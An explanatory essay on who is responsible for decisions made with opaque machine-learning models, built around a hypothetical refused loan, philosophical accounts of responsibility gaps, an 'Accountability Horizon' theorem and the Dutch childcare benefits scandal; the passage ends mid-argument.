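# Accountability for decisions of black-box models: who is responsible when the developer cannot see the internal rules

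## What is a black-box model, and what does accountability for it mean?

A black-box model is a computer model whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose internal rules they cannot read. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use such models when they decide who gets a loan, a job, a treatment or a benefit. The models learn their rules from records of past cases and often predict better than simpler methods. Accountability for them concerns who must answer for a decision based partly on a rule nobody could read.

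In a hypothetical case, a person applies to a bank for a loan. The bank uses a model bought from an outside company to turn the applicant's data into a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means that repayment is more likely. The applicant scores 0.30, below the bank's lending threshold of 0.55. A loan officer, who has the power to overrule the score, sees it and confirms the refusal. The applicant asks why the score was so low, but none of the people involved can say, including the officer, the bank's managers and the engineers who built the model.

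The company that built and trained the model is the developer. The bank, which uses it on real people, is the deployer. The loan officer is the reviewer, and the applicant is the affected person. In a small firm one person might fill several of these roles, but in finance the developer and deployer are often separate. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that three quarters of UK financial firms were already using some form of AI. According to *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, from the trade news site Finextra, outside suppliers provided a third of the uses, up from 17% in 2022, and nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it.

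### Rules people can check and rules they cannot

The applicant's question can be answered with an older kind of model, the credit scorecard. The software company MathWorks defines a scorecard in *About Credit Scorecards* as a lookup table that turns characteristics of a borrower, such as age and income, into points. The points add up to the credit score.

*When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) describes how analysts build a credit scorecard. They first define a bad loan, such as one with a payment 90 days overdue within a fixed period. They then choose which characteristics to use, partly by judgement, and divide each into bands. Each band gets a "weight of evidence", which is the natural logarithm of the share of good borrowers who fall in it divided by the share of bad borrowers who do. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then estimates how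 heavily each characteristic should count. Finally, the analysts scale the results so that each increase of a set number of points doubles the odds of repayment.

Suppose that 40% of the borrowers who repaid had spent more than five years in the same job, compared with 20% of those who defaulted. The weight of evidence for that band is ln(0.40/0.20) = ln 2, or about 0.69. If the regression gives time in job a coefficient of 1, and the bank wants 20 points to double the odds, the band is worth 20 points. Anyone at the bank can redo this calculation on paper and tell refused applicants which bands lost them the most points.

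The regression here also learned its weights from data, so learning from data does not by itself make a model unreadable. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) offers a more useful classification. "Hand-coded" systems follow rules that people wrote. "Glass-box" systems, more often called interpretable models, learn rules that experts can still inspect. One example is the logistic regression that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses to score families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. Auditors can look up which variables raise a score. Black-box systems, such as deep neural networks, learn rules that even experts cannot readily inspect. The boundary is gradual, since a regression with thousands of variables can be too complex for a person to follow, and so can thousands of interacting hand-written rules.

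A neural network, the kind of model furthest past that border, is built differently from a scorecard. The developer picks a general mathematical form with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and sets them to roughly random values. The model then produces a probability of default for a past borrower whose outcome the developer already knows. A formula measures the error, commonly as the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. If the borrower defaulted, a predicted default probability of 0.9 gives an error of about 0.11, while a prediction of 0.1 gives an error of about 2.30. An algorithm works out which way to move each parameter to make the error slightly smaller, moves them, and repeats the process over a great many past cases. Nobody writes down a rule about income or missed payments, and whatever rule emerges is spread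 across the parameters.

*Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti et al., 2025) describes a model of this type in use at the digital bank Nubank. Its core is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, with 330 million parameters. The team first trained it to predict the next item in customers' transaction histories, then tuned it to predict default. The bank uses it for credit decisions on all its customers in one market, more than 100 million people.

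The Nubank team knows that this model was trained on 203 million rows of data, with 291 prepared features alongside the raw transactions, to predict whether a customer would be 65 days late on a payment six months later. The team chose the training method, and its tests showed a 1.25% relative improvement over the previous model in AUC, which measures how often a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who paid. It also caught a fault in its records, where early repayments on buy-now-pay-later purchases changed the timestamps of transactions and leaked future information into past data. But Braithwaite and colleagues write that the features such models learn "may not be obvious to data scientists".

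The developer in the loan case is in much the same position. Its engineers could print every parameter and retrace every multiplication that led to 0.30, but they can't describe those multiplications in terms a person could weigh, such as "two missed payments last spring counted heavily". Test results don't provide that description because they only measure how well the model sorts thousands of borrowers. A model that does this well may still have marked this applicant down for a bad reason. Separate methods can probe the model from outside for patterns in its predictions, but that is different from reading the rule.

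A bank would replace its scorecard with a black-box model mostly for accuracy. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods found gains of 3 to 5 points of AUC for techniques that combine many models. Better prediction also saves money, and *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) cites estimates that machine learning could cut a bank's required regulatory capital by 12.4% to 17%.

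It is less clear how many lenders have made the switch. Both of those papers describe logistic regression as still the dominant method, the first specifically for regulated retail lending. Braithwaite and colleagues, by contrast, write that most production systems feed prepared features into models such as gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees and are already harder to follow than a scorecard. The two accounts may describe different lenders. Larger models are also coming into banking. *CADENCE* (2026) describes how the payments company Revolut trained a family of models with up to a billion parameters on 24 billion banking events and adapted them to credit scoring, among other tasks.

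### Where the opacity comes from

People may be unable to explain a model's decision for several reasons, which call for different remedies. In the 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical expertise, and the complexity of what the model has learned.

All three kinds of opacity could be present in the refused loan. The developer may keep the parameters and training data from the bank as trade secrets. Disclosure removes that kind of opacity, at least for whoever receives the files, and a contract, a regulator or a court can compel it. A second kind would remain for the loan officer, who would not know how to read the files. Disclosure helps there only if someone with the right training is available, and the bank can hire or train people for this.

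Complexity is the hardest cause of opacity to remove. Even if the developer published everything, the best experts would have an enormous list of numbers and still not know what rules the model follows. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that expert inspection stops being feasible as models grow, so auditors have to rely on approximate explanations and on testing how the model behaves.

When a company declines to explain a decision, it matters whether the reason is secrecy or complexity. The company could choose to end the secrecy, but the complexity comes from its earlier choice of that type of model, which it cannot undo when a refused applicant calls.

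### Four things "responsible" can mean

When the applicant asks who is responsible for the refusal, "responsible" can mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes these meanings with the help of a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Four matter most for the refused loan: having caused the outcome, deserving blame for it, owing an account of it, and owing compensation.

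Of the four kinds of responsibility, causing the result is the easiest to establish but settles the least. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the result. By that test, the refusal has many causes. The developer trained the model. The bank set the threshold, and the same score would have led to a loan if the threshold had been below 0.30. The officer could have overruled the score. The model is also a cause, but in their view it cannot be responsible in the other three ways, because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person and an AI system cannot choose to act differently.

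A person can help cause harm without being to blame for it. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, imagines a guest who knocks over a valuable vase. The guest is not to blame if a child running down the hall sent the guest stumbling into it, or if somebody had just put the vase behind a door that the guest then opened.

Owing an account comes in between, and people often confuse it with blame. In another of Duff's examples, a neighbour admits to having driven into your parked car and badly damaged it. You shouldn't blame the neighbour yet, because the steering may have failed or a small boy may have run into the road. But you can expect an explanation, and you can criticise a neighbour who shrugs and walks off. The duty to explain holds before anyone knows whether the neighbour was at fault, and even if it turns out that the neighbour wasn't.

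This duty is called answerability, and it is also what "accountability" means in the narrow sense. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator or parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

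A black-box model first weakens answerability. When the applicant asks for a justification, "the score was 0.30" only restates the result. The bank can explain why it bought the model, how it tested it and why it set the threshold at 0.55. Those answers may justify the bank's policy, but they don't show whether the policy treated this applicant properly.

Compensation is a matter of liability, the legal duty to make up for a harm or bear a penalty, and a party can be liable without being to blame. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrongdoing even if the employer acted properly. *What's my role?* (2024) holds that a party can be liable without having causally contributed to the harm, whereas Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary for liability. In the loan case, a court might in principle order the bank to pay even if no one at the bank was to blame.

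### Control and knowledge

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, each necessary and together sufficient. The person must have had enough control over the action and been sufficiently aware of what it was and what it would bring about. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds this pairing at the core of Hart's work and traces it back at least to Aristotle.

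On one standard reading, control means that the person could have done otherwise. Duff's guest, shoved by the child, could not. Knowledge is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of John, who presses a wall button that he mistakes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, it seems, John would need to be aware of what he was doing, what made it wrong, what might follow, and what he could have done instead. Philosophers dispute each of these requirements, and many ask only that the person could reasonably have foreseen the harm. That weaker standard matters a great deal for companies that choose to work with models whose internal rules they cannot see.

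Suppose the refusal was wrong because the low score rested on something that has no bearing on whether the applicant would repay. The loan officer had control, at least on paper, and met most of the knowledge condition. The officer knew that this was a refusal, that the applicant would go without the money, and that the score could be overruled. But the officer did not know what made the refusal wrong, and could not have learned it from the score or anything else on the screen.

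The developer's engineers controlled the data, the objective and the training, and they understood the model in general better than anyone at the bank did. But they had never heard of this applicant and, like the officer, could not read the rule behind the 0.30. The bank's managers chose the model and the threshold, but knew less about the model than the engineers and less about the applicant than the officer. If harm is done and none of these people meets both conditions, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap.

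## Why is it hard to say who is responsible?

The term "responsibility gap" comes from *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004). Matthias begins with ordinary machines, for which it is usually easy to say who is responsible. If someone uses a candle in the normal way and burns down the house, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Matthias explains this difference in terms of control. Instructions let users predict what a device will do, and everyone knows how to use a candle without reading them. Users who can predict what a device will do are in control of it and take on responsibility for the results. No instructions cover an exploding candle, so its user had little control over it and the manufacturer is responsible.

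Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias's argument runs in four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it.
2. To control a machine, people must be able to predict what it will do.
3. Neither the maker nor the user of a learning machine can predict what it will do.
4. So neither is responsible for what it does, and there is nobody else to hold responsible.

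Matthias's argument depends mostly on the claim about prediction, which he defends with a short history of programming. Programmers who write every line of a program can inspect it, explain it and fix it, so they are responsible for its errors. They lose that ability with a neural network, and some machines also keep learning by trial and error while people use them. Tests of such a machine go out of date, and errors are part of how it improves.

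Matthias gives the example of an office tower's lift system that keeps adjusting to the flow of passengers. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach a minimum, but could not have predicted this wait. Matthias argues that statistics don't help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out a failure in any one of them. A footnote adds that the manufacturer might still be at fault for selling the lifts without a proper warning, but Matthias treats that as a separate question.

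The argument only partly fits the refused loan. If the developer's model keeps learning from new loans, it resembles the lift. If the developer froze the model after training, the same application should get the same score every time, and the developer could have discovered the 0.30 by running the model on that application. But nobody could have told from the parameters which creditworthy applicants would score badly. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of ignorance excuses anyone.

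Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons. Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. But the more autonomous the aircraft, the less its programmers or the commanding officer controlled what it did, and nobody can punish a machine. Since a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths in it, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls this the classic statement of the argument.

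Matthias concluded instead that society could not do without learning machines, so morality and law would have to adapt. Matthias later put more emphasis on power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and the rich "who can afford to ignore every rule".

A slide from a 1979 IBM presentation, which appears in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), is closer to Sparrow's view. It states that a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. The bank could reply that a loan officer makes the decision. Sparrow accepts a version of that reply, at least for the near future, because a human who approves each attack can answer for it. It is less clear that a loan officer can answer for a loan decision without knowing the reasons for the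 score.

### Many hands

Responsibility can also be hard to assign when people fully understand the machine. In a 1996 essay on computers and accountability, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the "problem of many hands". When many people contribute to a harm, those closest to it often did not make the decisions that led to it.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) describes the levels at which responsibility becomes hard to assign. In a software company, usually no one person is responsible for every development decision. Separate teams write separate parts and use code from outside the company. The finished program also depends on other programs and on hardware that may be faulty.

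Machine learning increases the number of people involved. Some turn a business question into something a model can learn, and others collect the data, choose the type of model, train many versions, select one and monitor it in use. A team may also start from a model that another company trained, which adds the people who worked on that model.

The loan case has such a chain. Suppose the developer bought records of past loans from a data supplier. One of the lenders in those records used the code "closed" both for loans that borrowers had repaid early and for loans it had written off. The model learned to treat early repayment as a bad sign, and the applicant had once repaid a loan early.

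| | What they knew | What they did not know | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | That "closed" covered two kinds of loan | What a model would learn from the code | Separated the two kinds, or warned the developer |
| Developer | How it trained the model, and how well the model ranked past borrowers overall | What the code covered, and what the model had made of it | Asked about the code, or checked the scores of people who had repaid early |
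| Bank | Its threshold of 0.55 and the developer's test results | What was in the training data | The threshold, the choice of model, or the checks before a refusal |
| Loan officer | The applicant's history, including the loan repaid early | That early repayment had lowered the score | The refusal itself |

None of these lapses looks serious on its own, yet any of the four parties could have prevented the refusal. This difficulty differs from the one Matthias described, in which the lift manufacturer could not have had the relevant knowledge. In the loan case, that knowledge was divided among the four parties, who might have found the fault in an afternoon by comparing their records. Cooper and colleagues likewise regard tracing harm through borrowed models as a solvable technical problem.

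It is also unclear whom the developer must answer to. The fault lowered the scores of everyone who had repaid a loan early, but many of them may still have cleared the threshold. Cooper and colleagues ask whether, in such cases, everyone who faced a higher risk of harm is entitled to an answer, or only those who were harmed.

The developer can also avoid the question by calling the refusal an expected error. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a skin cancer detector that is 94% accurate. As long as it performs as promised, its developers can say they always expected some misdiagnoses. In the loan case this excuse would be false, because the refusal came from a mistake in the data that someone could have corrected. But people outside the company would find it hard to tell an avoidable error from an unavoidable one.

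Some philosophers respond to the problem of many hands by distributing responsibility among everyone involved. This is reasonable, but Coeckelbergh (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* that it leaves open how large each share should be. People may not know the full extent of everyone's contribution, and each party has an interest in playing down its own.

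### Four kinds of gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish a gap in culpability, or blame, from gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility.

A culpability gap occurs when people have done something wrong but all have a legitimate excuse. In the loan case, each party could point to what it did not know. People have new excuses when a model is opaque, though Santoni de Sio and Mecacci acknowledge that companies and bureaucracies produced such gaps long before AI. They also worry that people who can regularly escape blame will have less reason to take care.

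A moral accountability gap exists when one person cannot explain a decision to another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who relies on an AI system and cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis. The loan officer is in the same position, even if the refusal was correct.

Public accountability is answerability as it applies to public bodies. The bank is private, so suppose it was lending under a government guarantee scheme and parliament asked the minister why the scheme had turned so many people away. The minister would have to ask the bank, and the bank would have to ask the developer, which might be unwilling or unable to say. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite reports of this happening in the United States, where private contractors could not or would not explain failures in the systems some states used to allocate welfare benefits.

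Active responsibility is the obligation to prevent future harm. The developer's engineers might believe that their job is to improve the model's accuracy and that refused applicants are somebody else's concern. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would call this a failure to recognise an obligation. Other people recognise the obligation but lack the training or power to meet it. A loan officer might know that unusual files deserve a second look, but have only a few minutes for each and a manager who discourages overruling the score.

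Because these gaps have different causes, closing one can leave the others open. A court could order the bank to compensate the applicant without anyone learning why the score was 0.30. The developer could also explain the score fully and, in doing so, show that nobody was to blame.

### When the records are incomplete

Before anyone can divide up responsibility, they have to establish what happened. The bank's log contains the application and the score of 0.30. If the developer has updated the model since the refusal, that record is not enough, because running the application again would test a different model. To reconstruct the original result, an investigator also needs to know which version produced it, what threshold applied that day and how the software was configured, including what value it filled in when an applicant left a box blank.

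The missing details matter because they affect who is responsible. If the bank kept using a version that the developer had withdrawn, the bank bears some responsibility. If the version was current and the developer had set a bad default for blank boxes, the fault is more likely the developer's. A log that holds only inputs and outputs can show that the applicant received a low score, but not whose decision made it low.

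Responsibility is even harder to assign further back in the chain. Coeckelbergh notes that AI software often has a long history, in which different people collect, sell, process and analyse the data at different times, and others may later use a program for a purpose other than the one it was built for. Without a record of this history, nobody can attribute responsibility for the software's results.

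Even detailed logs may not settle a dispute. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) studied groups of AI agents that command machines in places such as factories and warehouses. They argue that engineers designed existing logs for debugging, so these logs cannot prove an entry's author, the sequence of the entries or that the record is complete. In a benchmark they cite, the best of one class of automated methods identified which agent caused a failure in 53.5% of cases, and the step at which it went wrong in only 14.2%. Credit scoring usually involves a much simpler sequence of steps, so these figures don't apply to the bank.

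Du and Chen can replay an incident exactly only if they have the same model weights, software that behaves identically each time, and the same random starting values. If an outside provider runs the model and does not guarantee these conditions, repeated runs offer only statistical evidence. Better record-keeping could remove much of this difficulty, but only for decisions made after it begins.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

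Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that in some systems even complete records would not be enough. They imagine dividing responsibility for an outcome into shares, and set four conditions, or axioms, for a legitimate division:

- Attributability: only parties who had some causal effect on the outcome can have a share.
- Foreseeability bound: nobody's share can be larger than the probability with which that party could have foreseen the outcome.
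- Non-vacuity: at least one party must have more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies to feedback loops of people and AI agents, in which each member reacts to what others do. For each AI agent in the loop, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They derive that if the smallest of these products is *a*, nobody in the loop can foresee the loop's joint outcome with a probability greater than 1 − *a*.

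In a loop of *n* members, each share can be at most 1 − *a*, so the shares can total at most *n*(1 − *a*). Completeness requires them to total 1, which is impossible if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the Accountability Horizon. For a loop of three, it is about 0.667. If *a* is 0.7, each of the three members can have a share of at most 0.3, so the total is at most 0.9 and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

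These shares can go to AI agents as well as to people. If only people can be responsible, as Porter and colleagues hold, the result is much stricter. In a loop with one person, that person's share is at most 1 − *a*, so some responsibility goes unassigned whenever *a* is above zero.

Tibebu and Shemtaga took no measurements from systems in use and do not show that any real organisation meets the conditions. They invented three examples, two of which contain a mixed loop of three members. In the first, a clinic with five physicians and three AI agents, *a* is 0.175, far below the threshold. In the second, a trading firm, it is 0.621, just below the threshold. The third is a government office where officials review everything the AI systems produce and nothing flows back, so it has no loop and the theorem does not apply. Their tests on 3,000 randomly generated systems confirm that the mathematics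 behaves as they say.

The refused loan resembles the government office. The model gives the officer a score and does not react to what the officer does with that application. If the developer later retrained the model on officers' decisions, that would create a kind of loop, but a slow one, and the theorem concerns reactions within a single decision period.

Even without a loop, there may be no one who can answer for the outcome. Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that a legitimate division of responsibility always exists below the threshold also assumes that the parties' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 1. With an opaque model, those chances may add up to less. If the data supplier, developer, bank and officer each had a 10% chance of foreseeing the wrongful refusal, their shares of responsibility could total no more than 0.4.

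The foreseeability bound is open to doubt, because it means that someone who knowingly takes a 1% risk of killing a stranger, and does kill one, can bear at most 1% of the responsibility. Completeness is also questionable, because responsibility need not be divided into shares of a fixed total. Du and Chen grade each party separately and do not require the grades to add up to 1. Their measure of causal involvement would give all four parties in the loan case a full score of 1 if each could have reversed the refusal by acting differently. They assess culpability separately and assign it only to a party that also breached a duty.

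### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013, the Dutch tax authorities, who administered childcare benefits, began using a "risk classification model" to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model could learn from experience and change how it worked without programmers writing the changes. It used Dutch citizenship as an input and gave applicants without it higher risk scores. When the model selected a family, the authorities suspended the family's benefits and opened an investigation.

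The officials who used the model had no details of the information behind a high score. Parents learned even less. The authorities asked them for more evidence that they qualified, but often did not answer when parents asked what was wrong or missing.

The model selected which families came under suspicion, partly on the basis of nationality, but people decided what happened next. Officials treated small mistakes, such as a missing signature or a late payment towards the cost of care, as signs of fraud. They also had a financial motive, because the tax authorities had to show that they recovered enough money from the accused to cover the cost of fraud detection. Under harsh rules, which officials interpreted rigidly, parents then had to repay large sums at once. Some families fell into debt or lost their homes, and some parents' relationships broke down.

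Both the model and the authorities' response to its scores contributed to the harm. If the authorities had picked families at random, the selection would not have discriminated by nationality, but a missing signature could still have ruined a parent. If they had kept the model but responded to a high score by phoning the parent and offering a chance to correct the form, the selection would still have been discriminatory but would have done far less harm. Amnesty International also does not attribute all the harm to the model.

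Matthias's argument explains little of this. The model's learned rules may have been unpredictable, but someone had made citizenship an input, and nobody needed to read the rules to know that. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a shift that fits the case better. As public agencies automate, discretion moves from the officials who deal with citizens to the technical staff who design the systems and handle the data, and the public seldom sees their work.

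The scandal became public in 2018. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported on the use of applicants' nationality in July 2020, and a parliamentary committee published its findings, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that December. Using both reports and government documents, Amnesty International concluded that the model amounted to racial profiling. It also found that the tax authorities had not assessed the risks to human rights before using the model, and that supervision had failed, partly because it was fragmented. Amnesty International reported that the authorities had falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, most of them from low-income families.

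The cabinet took responsibility collectively and resigned in January 2021, the month after the committee's report. The government also announced a fixed sum in compensation for each victim, which Amnesty International criticised for ignoring individual circumstances and offering no effective redress for discrimination. Parents had been unable to get meaningful information about how the model had treated their cases, and neither the resignation nor the payment could provide it.

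The dispute over such profiling continued after that cabinet left office. In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because it risked discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

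## Does not knowing how the model works excuse its makers and users?

Everyone in the loan case can truthfully say that they did not know why the score was low, and ignorance often does excuse people. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, imagines a driver whose drink somebody has secretly drugged, and who then hits and kills a pedestrian. It would be unfair to blame this driver, who did not know the risk and had lost control of the car. A driver who chose to get drunk is to blame, despite having no more control at the moment of the crash.

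### Choosing not to know

Philosophers explain a drunk driver's guilt by tracing it to an earlier choice. When ordering the drinks, the driver was in control and could foresee that driving home might kill someone. Lacking control or knowledge excuses people only if the lack is not their fault. *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Mainz, Munch and Bjerring, 2023) reports that this reasoning has led some philosophers to doubt that responsibility gaps are possible.

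The philosopher Holly Smith coined the term "benighting act" for an act that culpably worsens a person's own knowledge. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) applies the idea to medicine. In its example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant but defers to a black-box model, which has a better record and classes the tumour as benign. The radiologist orders no biopsy, and the patient dies. Lang and colleagues hold the radiologist and the hospital responsible for choosing to rely on a model whose errors they could neither predict nor explain, but not for the model's prediction itself.

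The same argument applies to the developer in the loan case. When it sold the model, it knew that some creditworthy applicants would get low scores and that nobody could say which ones. It could have tested the model more, built an interpretable one or chosen not to sell. It did not need to foresee this particular refusal to be responsible for it, just as the drunk driver did not need to know which pedestrian would be on the road.

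According to a post about autonomous weapons from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, there is no responsibility gap if people knowingly deploy a weapon that will commit war crimes. A gap is most plausible if they do not know that the weapon could commit one. The developer falls between these two cases, because it knows that the model will wrongly refuse some people but not which people or why.

Comparing a careless developer with a careful one tests the tracing argument. The careless developer measures only how well its model ranks past borrowers overall and never asks what the code "closed" covers. The careful developer asks lenders what their codes mean, compares the scores of borrowers with different histories and warns banks about applicants unlike those in its data. Its model still wrongly marks down an applicant because of a rare combination of harmless details that no reasonable test would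 have covered.

Tracing works well for the careless developer in the loan case, which skipped checks that would have prevented the refusal. If its model had made the undetectable mistake instead, more checks would not have helped the applicant. The developer would still be to blame for its carelessness, but less clearly for the refusal.

The only earlier choice for which a careful developer could be blamed is the decision to sell the model. If it is wrong to sell any product that will sometimes fail in unknown ways, then the makers of most medicines are to blame for every rare side effect. If it isn't wrong, the careful developer has a good excuse and part of the responsibility gap remains. Lang and colleagues run into this difficulty when they point out that doctors who refuse to use the model are left with human bias and error, so doctors will be "culpably ignorant of something" whatever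 they choose. But it is hard to see how ignorance can be culpable if every option involves some.

The drunk driver is to blame because he takes a foreseeable risk with other people's lives without a good reason. An ambulance driver who speeds to a hospital also takes such a risk, but has a good reason to. Whether the developer is to blame likewise depends on whether the risk was reasonable, given how much the model improved on an interpretable one, how badly its errors could hurt people and how easily the developer could have found more of them. A developer who cannot read the model's rules has a reason to test it more, not an excuse to test it less, because they cannot find its faults by inspection.

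### Is there a gap at all?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises the argument as two possibilities. If we can trace the harm to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, nobody is a fitting target for blame, so demanding that somebody take it is a mistake, and there is still no gap.

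Khomkhunsorn also rejects the gap in blame, using a distinction between strong and weak control from the philosophers Johannes Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler. Matthias seems to assume the strong conception, on which people are responsible only for what they control fully and directly. Khomkhunsorn argues that responsibility requires only weak control, which can be partial or indirect. A developer has this kind of control through its choice of data and tests. Some harm is still nobody's fault, because nobody intended it, nobody was negligent, and nobody could control it.

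In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Königs challenges those who worry about responsibility gaps to explain when they occur and why anyone should be concerned about them. Oimann and Tollon suggest in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025) that much of the dispute repeats older disagreements about responsibility, particularly over how important attitudes such as resentment are.

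Another, more practical way to deny the gap is to appeal to accepted standards, much as the developers of the skin cancer detector could call its misdiagnoses expected. On this view, if a model meets the standard, its errors wrong nobody. A doctor's overall impression of a patient can also be opaque, and medicine tolerates that. Lang and colleagues reply that this argument is circular because it presupposes that meeting the standard makes the errors morally acceptable.

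The denials are persuasive about blame, since there is no reason to think every harm has a culprit. But blame is only part of what people want after a harm. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), points out that a gap involves both an absence of responsibility and a need for it. The movements of the planets leave no gap, because nobody needs to be responsible for them. The refused applicant may not need to see anyone punished, but does need someone to find the error and correct the score.

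Khomkhunsorn also regards this as the more urgent problem. People who rely on automated systems can come to feel that the results are not their doing. Cummings (2006) called this psychological distance a "moral buffer". They may then see no reason to explain a harmful result or prevent the next one.

### Answering without being at fault

Kiener argues that when AI causes harm, there are usually too many responsible people rather than too few. He starts from the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who, without being at fault, runs over and kills a child. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be callous for him to call the death bad luck and walk away. The child's parents are entitled to an account of what happened.

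Kiener calls this duty "strict moral answerability". On this view, people must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did not neglect that duty. Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when people fail to do what they had reason to do, they still have a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today, as promised, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. Similarly, the lorry driver can no longer avoid the accident but can still answer to the parents.

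By this test, the data supplier, the developer, the bank and the officer must all answer for the refusal. All four contributed to it, and Kiener assumes that everyone involved in developing or using an AI system has some duty to guard against the harms it typically risks. A small contribution may weaken the duty to answer but does not remove it, and the number of people involved does not reduce it.

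Kiener admits that this abundance of responsible parties creates a problem, because the applicant cannot realistically pursue all four and singling one out would be arbitrary and unjust.

The answers might also disappoint the applicant. Kiener distinguishes being answerable from being able to explain in detail. If everyone knows that the lorry driver was not at fault, it may be enough for the driver to say so and acknowledge what happened. But unlike the child's parents, who know how their child died, the applicant does not know why the score was 0.30. All four parties could express regret and describe the care they took without anyone mentioning the loan repaid early.

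Other philosophers object that strict answerability is not real moral responsibility, or that it leaves the gap in blame open. Kiener replies that if people could fairly hold each other answerable, it is unclear why they would also need someone to blame. If the answers showed that someone had been at fault, blame could follow.

Kiener and the philosopher David Enoch have also argued that people can make themselves responsible by declaring that they are. People already create new duties for themselves by making promises. A declaration could commit a developer to investigating a refusal and apologising for it, though it cannot make an innocent person guilty. Kiener thinks the strongest objection is that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Strict answerability offers the reply that the developer was already answerable, and that its declaration allows the applicant to single it out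 without injustice.

According to Khomkhunsorn, the philosopher Trystan Goetze calls the responsibility of people who design and operate an AI system "vicarious responsibility". Tibebu and Shemtaga note that Goetze bases it on "moral entanglement", a tie between a person and an outcome. Parents also have vicarious responsibility when their child breaks a neighbour's window, and should apologise and offer to pay even if they did nothing wrong.

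It is hard to say where such ties end. An engineer, for example, might have worked on the loan model for a month and then left the company. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* (2025) suggests one way to narrow the search: look for people who controlled the prerequisites of the outcome and expected to benefit from it. That points more to the developer and the bank, which expected to profit from the model, than to a salaried officer.

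### Can people decline responsibility?

Lang and colleagues propose that the people involved in black-box medical AI volunteer to take responsibility for its errors, even if they are not to blame. They divide this responsibility according to what each party already does. Programmers and their companies would take responsibility for anticipating errors and preventing repeats. Hospitals and their staff would take responsibility for explaining the model's recommendations to patients and for making amends after a harm. The radiologist in their example would then not have to bear all the responsibility.

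If people can volunteer for responsibility, they can presumably also refuse it. Lang and colleagues accept this but argue that refusing would be wrong. They use the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation". A supererogatory act goes beyond duty, like running into a burning building to save a stranger, and someone who does not perform it has normally done nothing wrong. In Cohen's forced cases, the only options are an especially praiseworthy act and one that is wrong but blameless.

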